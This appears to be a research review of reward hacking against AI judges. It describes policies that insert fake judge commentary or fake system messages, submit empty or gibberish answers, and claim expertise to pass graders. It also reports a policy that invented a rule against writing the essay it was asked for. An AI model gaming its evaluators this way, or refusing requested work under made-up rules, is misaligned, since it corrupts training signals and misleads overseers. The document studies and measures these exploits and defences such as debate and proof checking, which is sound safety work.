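It is less clear why the reasoning judges share the gold-standard judge's weakness. They may have copied it, since they learned by imitating its reasoning. Policies trained against judges that learned by reinforcement alone exploited those judges without fooling the gold-standard judge, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, imitation may have made the judges good enough to block the easier exploits, leaving only those that fool most language models. GPT-4.1's failure fits this second explanation because none of the judges had imitated it, although it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

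The two Qwen policies also earned high gold scores after training on reasoning judges, but they did much worse than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard. What they learned may have worked mainly on the gold-standard judge and the small judges trained to imitate it, which would suggest that the high scores came from the small judges copying the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap on Arena-Hard to differences between the original models. A cleaner experiment would train the small judges to imitate one strong model and use an unrelated one to score the policies.

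It would also include human judges, since no person scored any of these outputs. People would almost certainly score the inspected Llama policy close to zero, because it refuses to write the essay they asked for. People can be fooled too, but probably not by the policy's made-up rule against writing essays. Human scores would be more informative for the Qwen policies and for the first 700 steps, when the slow rise in gold scores may have been real improvement.

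Some researchers choose a gold-standard judge from a different model family than the training judge to reduce shared errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this and measures the gap between the two judges' scores every 20 training steps, while warning that the gold-standard judge is "not ground truth". Its method cancels out any constant bias in either judge, but it misses an exploit that fools both. The policy uses such an exploit more as training goes on, so the bias grows, yet the gap stays small while quality falls.

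### When the gold-standard judge does not reason

Nobody appears to have repeated the Meta and Yale experiment exactly, but a similar one in October 2026 got nearly the opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had given more votes. It answered without reasoning and was right about 79% of the time on human-written stories.

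Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to predict its choices, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning first. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge picked the better one.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but they did worse as sources of reward. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained on the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak under the gold-standard judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for policies trained on judges that answered immediately. Training a judge for longer could also make it a worse source of reward. A 4B reasoning judge saved partway through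 training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the finished version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that their choice of gold-standard judge could explain this apparent evidence that reasoning makes exploitation worse. The gold-standard judge answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the small judges that do the same. The researchers checked two pairs of policies with a different, much larger judge. Based on the gold ratings, stories from the policies trained against immediate-answer judges should have won about 69% of comparisons in one pair and 82% in the other. Those stories actually won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared under the larger judge, but the sample was small, and this judge was also a Qwen3 model that answers immediately.

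The two experiments suggest that a policy's gold score depends heavily on how closely its training judge resembles the gold-standard judge. When the gold-standard judge reasoned, the highest-scoring policies had been trained against small judges that imitated its reasoning, and when it answered immediately, they had been trained against small judges that did the same. In both experiments, policies scored comparatively low when trained against reasoning judges that had learned only from the correctness of their verdicts. So neither experiment can settle whether reasoning reduces exploitation as a person would measure it.

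High gold scores did not guarantee good writing in the second experiment either. At its peak, a 4B policy trained against a 4B judge that answered immediately began 94% of its stories with the same line.

### Experiments with known answers

Mathematics avoids the problem because an answer key can replace the gold-standard judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasoned before answering and gave eight verdicts on each solution. The reward was the average of these verdicts, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

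The policy still exploited the reasoning judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written answer to fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. This is the best direct evidence that a judge's reasoning slows exploitation when exploitation is measured against the true answers. We can't say how much of the difference came from the hidden reasoning, because the weakened judge also had to write a shorter visible answer.

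The main exploit resembles the one in the Meta and Yale experiment. The policy learned to add commentary written as if it came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

The judge's visible evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge or its settings. A chess program's opponent can't make it search fewer plies, but a policy can learn to write outputs that a judge examines less carefully. OpenAI's attackers did this deliberately when they got models to reason less. A developer who pays for a judge that can reason at length may therefore get much less reasoning by the end of a run.

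Debate used the extra computation to add a critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy to play this role as well, rewarding it more the less the judge believed the solution. The judge read the critique before deciding, much as a chess program considers the opponent's reply. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic had to keep learning alongside the policy, since fixed critics did no better than having none. It also needed a word limit, without which it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for longer arguments.

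Zhou offers the best case for the removal view. The judge in that experiment solved each arithmetic problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted the answer only if it matched its own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed the share of problems it gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7%. When its verdicts served as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training. When the same model judged in the ordinary way, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%.

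Two rounds gave the policy little time to find the mistakes it shares with the judge, which are the ones it could still exploit. On programming problems, Zhou picked whichever of sixteen attempts the judge rated highest, then compared how often the judge passed these picks with how often they were actually correct. Having an 8B judge commit to its own solution first cut the difference from 38 percentage points to 23, but for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference rose from 59 to 64. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, so it can't yet replace a judge of essays.

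### The cost of a judge's reasoning

Running a reasoning judge can take as much compute as training the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used around 160 GPU-days. Because of the compute required, they did not build a reasoning judge larger than 8 billion parameters.

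The 8B judge's agreement improved less with each increase in effort. Going from low to medium effort made its reasoning 4.6 times as long and raised agreement by 6.1 points, while going from medium to high made the reasoning another 4.9 times as long but added only 3.4 points. Judging outputs in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time, since a group of eight outputs contains 28 pairs.

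A developer could spend the same money on a larger judge instead. In the story-writing experiment, increasing the judge's size kept helping even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among the judges tested with the 4B policy, a 14B judge that answered immediately did best by gold score. But Raychev and colleagues did not compare size and reasoning at equal cost.

Stopping training early might save money and preserve quality. In the Meta and Yale runs, gold scores began to rise steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps, or roughly 70 to 100 hours. If the Llama policy settled on deception at that point, the best time to stop was just before the rise.

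## Which exploit a policy finds, and what happens when it is blocked

Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed for this reason. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, received each question with its correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the same two-word phrase introducing reasoning, with no reasoning after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the outputs.

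Most judges have several such weaknesses. If a developer fixes one, the policy may go back to answering the questions, or it may exploit another.

### Empty answers and longer reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers (blanks, punctuation marks and stock opening phrases) on questions from five test sets. The judge from the collapsed run accepted 67% of them on average, while GPT-4o accepted 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. To test whether more computation helps, they had several open models reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts.

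| Judge | Questions | Accepted, immediate verdict | Accepted, reasoning and a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B | All five sets | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | General subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | School arithmetic | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | All five sets | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | School arithmetic | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Competition mathematics | 82.0% | 7.9% |

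So the extra computation nearly eliminated the weakness in some cases and made it much worse in others. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, overlooking what the policy wrote, so an empty answer passes when the judge's solution is right. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation. Judges solving the question themselves may also be why reasoning backfired on arithmetic, where the questions are easy to solve.

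We cannot predict which empty answer a policy will learn just from knowing which ones its judge accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a small judge they had fine-tuned to grade mathematics, and against the model it was fine-tuned from. After about 450 steps, the policy was exploiting the fine-tuned judge with single symbols and gibberish. No policy exploited the original model, although in a separate test it accepted 21% of gibberish answers, twice as many as the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies were too weak to find the original model's flaws.

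### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues offer a more exact explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure,

E = N · p · a,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern before training, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded exploits one would expect in a single step.

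The runs used 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem, so N is 256. The table shows the two leading patterns in each of two runs against the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A claim to be an expert system whose answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| First | An "explanation" of why the answer is correct, with no answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
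| Second | The same empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Second | A fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In the first run, the policy learned to claim expertise, even though the judge accepted the empty explanation more often. In the second, it learned to give the empty explanation, even though it initially produced the fake message more often. Both exploits took hold at step 60.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. Across the runs, the number of steps before a policy began using its first exploit was about 280 divided by the exposure.

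### What the policies learned in 36 runs

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tracked 14 patterns, nearly all of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, too few for exploitation to start within 300 training steps even if a judge accepted every one. So they first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%.

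They did 36 runs. They tested four judges on both easy and hard problems and three more on hard problems only, and they repeated each combination with all three starting policies. The remaining three runs were controls without planted patterns. For each pattern, they tracked the share of outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

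That happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in 2. Acceptance rates were better at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all than which would be exploited first. On the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and acceptance rate 94% of the time. A developer who checks only what a judge accepts will therefore learn most of what matters about its risks, but may patch the wrong weakness first.

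Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit than the model it came from. The more accurate judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. When the original model was the judge, its highest exposure reached the level of the exploited runs with only one of the three starting policies, and that was the run in which the policy exploited it.

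All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted response an adjusted reward, or advantage, of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight responses the judge accepts (q = 1/8), but 0.72 if the judge accepts five. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, so an exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems. The easy and hard sets also drew on different sources, which may have contributed.

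A policy gains most from an exploit on hard problems, which are also the problems where a judge is least likely to produce the correct answer itself.

### Blocking one exploit

Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by repeating four of the runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. They recorded beforehand which pattern they expected the policy to exploit instead.

In two of the runs, a patch blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had not been using that pattern, and it learned the same exploit as before. In the other two runs, the patch blocked the exploit that the policy had learned. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these two runs. In the other, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, barely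 above its 26% acceptance rate for all the policy's responses, so training hardly favoured that pattern.

These two runs are the most direct evidence that a policy trained against a language-model judge switches to another exploit when one is blocked. They probably exaggerate how quickly this happens, because fine-tuning had already taught the policy the replacement exploit. Attackers of retrained Go programs had to discover new exploits, which took hundreds of GPU-days.

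Exploits also replaced one another when none was blocked. Six runs had a second takeover, and in each the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. Some of the new patterns started with exposures as low as 0.89. Early in training, a pattern competes with ordinary responses, most of which the judge rejects. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, another pattern can gain only if it still appears occasionally and the judge accepts it more often than that exploit. In the first run in the table, the empty explanation had disappeared by then, and the claim of expertise lasted to the end of the run.

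The order in which a policy finds exploits matters for the exploitation gap. A policy that produces only one of these patterns is never right, so its gap equals the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern, which is 0.61 for the claim of expertise and 0.90 for the empty explanation. The first exploit a policy finds need not be the largest, and blocking it could widen the gap if the policy then settled on the empty explanation. Lyu and colleagues measured when a replacement took hold but did not compare the final gap with and without the patch, so their test shows that exploitation moved but not whether it shrank.

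### Judges that leave nothing to find

The same experiments contain equally clear evidence that developers can remove exploits. One judge, xVerify-0.5B, is a small model trained to compare answers. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues got the same result with a larger version. Throughout training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reference score, and the policy kept improving.

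Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model, did nearly as well without special training. It accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and none of the others. Even if a policy had produced those two patterns at the highest rate seen in any starting policy on hard problems, the exposure would have been below 0.17. Lyu and colleagues did not think it was worth training a policy against this model.

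Qwen3.6-35B, also from 2026, falls in between. It accepted a single symbol on 85% of problems, but the pattern it accepted next most often, a stock opening phrase, worked on only 3.2%. If a rule rejected the symbol, the phrase's exposure would be about 0.36 even for a policy that produced it in 4.4% of its responses. That rule would probably remove nearly all the exploitation that these patterns allow. The two judges whose learned exploits Lyu and colleagues blocked each accepted several patterns at high rates, so blocking one left others that the policy could find.

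Targeted training can block a whole group of exploits. Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7B judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and marked as wrong. The judge's acceptance rate for the ten empty answers fell to 0.1% on average, although none of them was in the training data. It still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. However, the test used a fixed list of answers. In Go, retrained programs also did well against known attacks, but new attacks then beat them.

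All these results come from problems with a reference answer and concern patterns researchers already knew about. A policy with more parameters or a longer training run might find others. Zhao's and Huang's policies, both with 7 billion parameters, found empty answers without anyone planting them.

### What longer reasoning would have to achieve

Lyu and colleagues kept each judge's reasoning effort fixed, and the judges that resisted best were not the ones that reasoned most. They limited xVerify to 16 tokens, just enough for a verdict, and ran both newer Qwen models with reasoning switched off. The two judges built to reason at length, with up to 2,048 tokens, were among those that policies exploited. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead, because a phrase in the answer can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches a verdict. But the judges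 Lyu and colleagues compared also differed in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Exposure can be used to estimate how far reasoning would need to lower a judge's acceptance rate to stop a pattern from taking hold. In the 36 runs, no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 took hold. At that level, a judge can accept up to 19% of the responses that show a pattern if the pattern makes up 4% of the policy's responses, but only 1.9% if it makes up 40%. Empty answers start out far rarer than either, but wrong solutions that look right, the main exploit in Wang's and Zhou's arithmetic experiments, can be very common from the start. The 1.92 figure is specific to this policy and to runs of 300 steps, and a longer run would give slower exploits time to develop.

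If longer reasoning halves every acceptance rate, every exposure halves too, so the policy still finds the same exploit first but takes about twice as long. A developer who stops training early might never see the exploit, but it would appear in a longer run.

If reasoning cut the acceptance rate of every one of these patterns to 1% or 2%, training would discourage them on most problems, because a pattern becomes less likely whenever the judge accepts it less often than the average response. Even an imperfect judge can therefore remove exploits. But on problems where the judge accepts almost nothing else, training would still reinforce a pattern that is accepted only 1% or 2% of the time.

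The worst case is reasoning that fixes all but one of the judge's weaknesses. A stricter judge rejects more of the other responses in each group, so by the formula above the surviving exploit gets a larger advantage. This uneven improvement seems realistic, since in Zhao's results reasoning nearly eliminated the 72B judge's errors on general subjects but made its arithmetic verdicts worse. Extra compute removes exploitation only if it pushes every pattern the policy can reach below the level at which the policy would learn it.

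### Training on rubrics

For essays and advice, many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

The size of a judge's error also does not determine whether a policy will exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a rubric judge give a bonus for one of four features: certain words, polite phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each flaw on two kinds of task. The bonus was always the same size, but exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and in two of the eight settings it never began. The policy found a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably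 because training on quality made the feature more common. They used the same judge throughout, so their results do not show how a better judge would affect exploitation.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b), and kept everything else the same. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three members of a panel of leading models from different companies rejected.

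| Judge in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors. They were of the same kinds, in nearly the same proportions: accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the response only implied, or accepting a response that was merely on the right general topic. This suggests that the stronger judge reduced exploitation of every kind, though not completely. If exploitation had moved to whatever that judge still missed, the mix of errors should have changed. On a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the policy trained with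 the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Some exploitation came from the rubrics themselves, so neither judge could have caught it by applying them more carefully. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge over the untrained model on 86% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults, so the policy could raise its score by adding material.

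Even so, the stronger judge reduced the total damage. The panel's ratings of overall quality, made without the rubrics on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points on medical questions when the policy trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 when it trained with the strong one. On science questions, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. These figures rest on one run per setting. The panel may also share errors with the training judges, as the gold-standard judge did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. And gpt-oss-120b differs from GPT-4o-mini in many ways besides how long it reasons, so the improvement can't be credited to extra computation alone.

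Addressing the remaining decline requires changing the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the policy never optimises the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

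## How far the record of game programs applies to AI judges

The rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win, whereas a judge's rubric can be faulty. A chess program that searches far enough ahead sometimes reaches a checkmate, which replaces its earlier estimates. A judge that reasons for longer about an essay usually arrives at another opinion from the same model. Each extra ply also shows the chess program a reply it had not considered, while a judge may only reread the essay. Games therefore probably overstate how much extra computation helps a judge.

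A judge can also do things that a chess search can't, such as looking up a source or applying a warning written in plain words. Wu thinks KataGo needs examples of nearly every kind of ring, whereas a developer can describe an exploit to a language model in a sentence. But describing the exploit doesn't always help. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the gold-standard judge still fell for the invented rule after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

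Attacking a judge is easier in some ways than attacking a Go program. A policy can submit an exploit directly, without having to reach a misjudged position through play. A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can reward small steps towards an exploit, whereas an untrained adversary learns little from losing every game to full-strength KataGo. The policy also gets many attempts. Lyu's small runs scored 256 outputs per update, or 76,800 over 300 updates, and larger runs can score thousands per update.

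In other ways, the Go results may overstate how much a policy would exploit an AI judge. The adversary could not outplay KataGo, so exploits were its only way to win, whereas a policy can often earn reward by doing the task well. The adversary also had more information about KataGo than a policy usually has about its judge.

A developer can also replace, retrain or check the judge during a run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) trained policies on programming problems with a weak checker, sent some of the passing outputs to a stronger checker, and changed the reward of any exploit the stronger one caught. The method needed half as many strong checks to suppress exploitation when it started with groups in which few outputs had passed. That fits Lyu's finding that an exploit earns the largest advantage when the judge accepts few other outputs in its group.

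### Rating advice after the outcome

Some judges do see something like the final position of a game. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the simulated customer could find out whether a product had the required feature before rating the assistant. Liang and colleagues set the true value of the outcome at −1 if the customer bought a product without that feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

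| When the customer rated the assistant | Model that simulated the outcome | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome | The assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The small simulator did nearly as well as the large one. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm if its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by trying to distort those predictions. The assistant could still learn to steer customers towards any product that the simulator overrates.

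Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in the two ways. Right after the conversation, they gave the assistant trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the average was 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. This is unusually good evidence for the removal view because it measures the benefit with real people. But both assistants had learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so neither could adapt to the judge that saw outcomes.

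Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead shrinks the error. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards at each step stay within a range of width R. Stopping after N steps then changes the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 with no lookahead, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that later consequences matter less and that the lookahead is accurate. The first assumption fails in chess, where losing a queen on ply 31 is as bad as losing it on ply 5. A product that breaks just after the simulated period would still get a good rating.

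### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is closer to a chess tablebase. Lean, the checker most popular with mathematicians, tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so a policy can't earn reward with a persuasive false proof unless the software has a bug. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how practical formalising proofs has become. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years to formalise. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

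Lean certifies the statement as somebody wrote it in code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The coded statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

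A policy wastes time on a false statement and earns undeserved reward for proving one that is too easy. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems, including many duplicates, and got 4,833 warnings. Some were false alarms, but 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. They describe one problem with contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. They also report that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, were accepted because of a bug in Lean's software, which its developers have since fixed.

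The risk is greater if the policy can influence the statement. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that an agent with access to the proof file may weaken the theorem, and prevents this by having a separate agent write the statement first and then freezing it. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) covers problems that require an answer as well as a proof. For example, a policy asked for all numbers whose square is 4 could answer "the numbers whose square is 4", and Lean would accept the trivial proof.

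Translating ordinary proofs into Lean creates another gap. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translator can change an argument so that Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but a judge grading the original proof has learned little about whether that proof works.

Proof checking has therefore moved the remaining errors into the statement, where they are much easier to control. If the developer fixes the statements before training, the policy can exploit faulty ones but can't create more, and a person needs to check each statement only once. Even a single check can be a big job. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Essays and advice can't be checked this way because they have no formal statement.

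### Graders that improve with the prover

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. It gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to a fatally flawed one, and it received more reward the closer its score was to an expert's. The grader could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers closed this loophole by adding a second grader that checks whether the reported faults exist.

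The prover learned from the grader's scores, and also had to assess its own proofs. Its reward, apart from a formatting requirement, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

A prover that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it correctly describes what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find in one reading. Shao and colleagues responded by grading each new proof many times and having the second grader confirm any reported faults. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score, and if no real fault turned up, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and trained the next grader on the results. People did no labelling in the last two rounds. This method combines more search with retraining, as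 the nine-round defence did in Go.

For the hardest contest problems, the final model generated and revised proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. If each check independently has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 miss it 3.8% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they all miss it 94% of the time, and if the checks can't detect that kind of flaw, they always miss it.

Human experts graded the final proofs, which solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The policy is therefore unlikely to have learned mainly to fool its grader. But the experts saw only the best proofs from a very large search. Shao and colleagues measured average proof quality with their own grader, and they did not compare policies trained against graders with different amounts of compute.

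### Flaws hidden in long arguments

Debate can also help with arguments that are too long for the judge to read. In a recursive debate, one model breaks its claim into smaller ones, the other picks one to dispute as false, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough to judge directly. If each claim is split into ten over five levels, the full argument has 100,000 claims at the lowest level, but the judge has to check only one.

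Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right but only about 50% likely if it is wrong. After enough of them, some are false, and the debater can use those to defend the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

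The simplest illustration from Barnes and Christiano uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of the claims about ranges must be false, but identifying it would require factoring the number, which is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest argument. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

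A judge can miss a flaw in a long argument much as a chess program misses a threat beyond its search depth, which is called the horizon effect, but the judge misses the flaw because the argument has too many parts. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 at random finds it 1% of the time, and checking 200 finds it 2% of the time. A dishonest debater can also make the argument longer without giving anything up, unlike a chess program that sacrifices a pawn for every delay. That removes the main reason the horizon effect became rare in chess.

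### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. The prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim where the estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

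Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with the conclusion being false, and whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error is about one point. The prover gains very little because its reward depends on the size of the error.

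The guarantee assumes, among other things, that an honest prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε for some modest ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies support it, one mistake reverses the conclusion and ρ is 50. An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose even though it is right. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean.

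The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The proven limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. A corrected version from July 2026 fixes an error in the original main theorem by redefining stability.

Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that a judge could trust arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. The new rules mostly avoid obfuscation by excluding the fragile arguments in which it could go undetected. This improves safety, but it also means that many correct arguments cannot win.

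*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of problem. The opponent can object that an argument is too fragile, or pick a subclaim at random with calculated probabilities. If the claim is false, the opponent picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ in each round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the opponent reaches a false claim that the judge can check at least once in 1,024 debates on average, even if each claim has 99 parts and the full argument has 9.5 billion. The guarantee applies to every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that relies only on human judgements can do substantially better, so the number of judgements needed still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

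Both results assume that the human judge answers the simplest questions correctly. They cover errors that the judge cannot check unaided, but not errors caused by the judge's own blind spots. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that, in practice, debate helps only when the critic gives the judge an advantage the judge can use.

### An experiment that would separate the views

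The theory can't show how large the remaining exploits are, but an experiment could. It would run one judge at, say, four levels of reasoning effort and train new policies against each level. It would use a single judge because switching between models, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, changes much more than compute. Measuring the gap at several points in every run would show the effect of training length and separate the three views, which predict different results.

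| View | Gap after short training | Gap after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Search removes errors | Smaller with more compute | Still smaller with more compute |
| Search moves errors | Smaller with more compute | About the same at every level, with different exploits |
| Search adds errors | May be larger with more compute | Larger with more compute |

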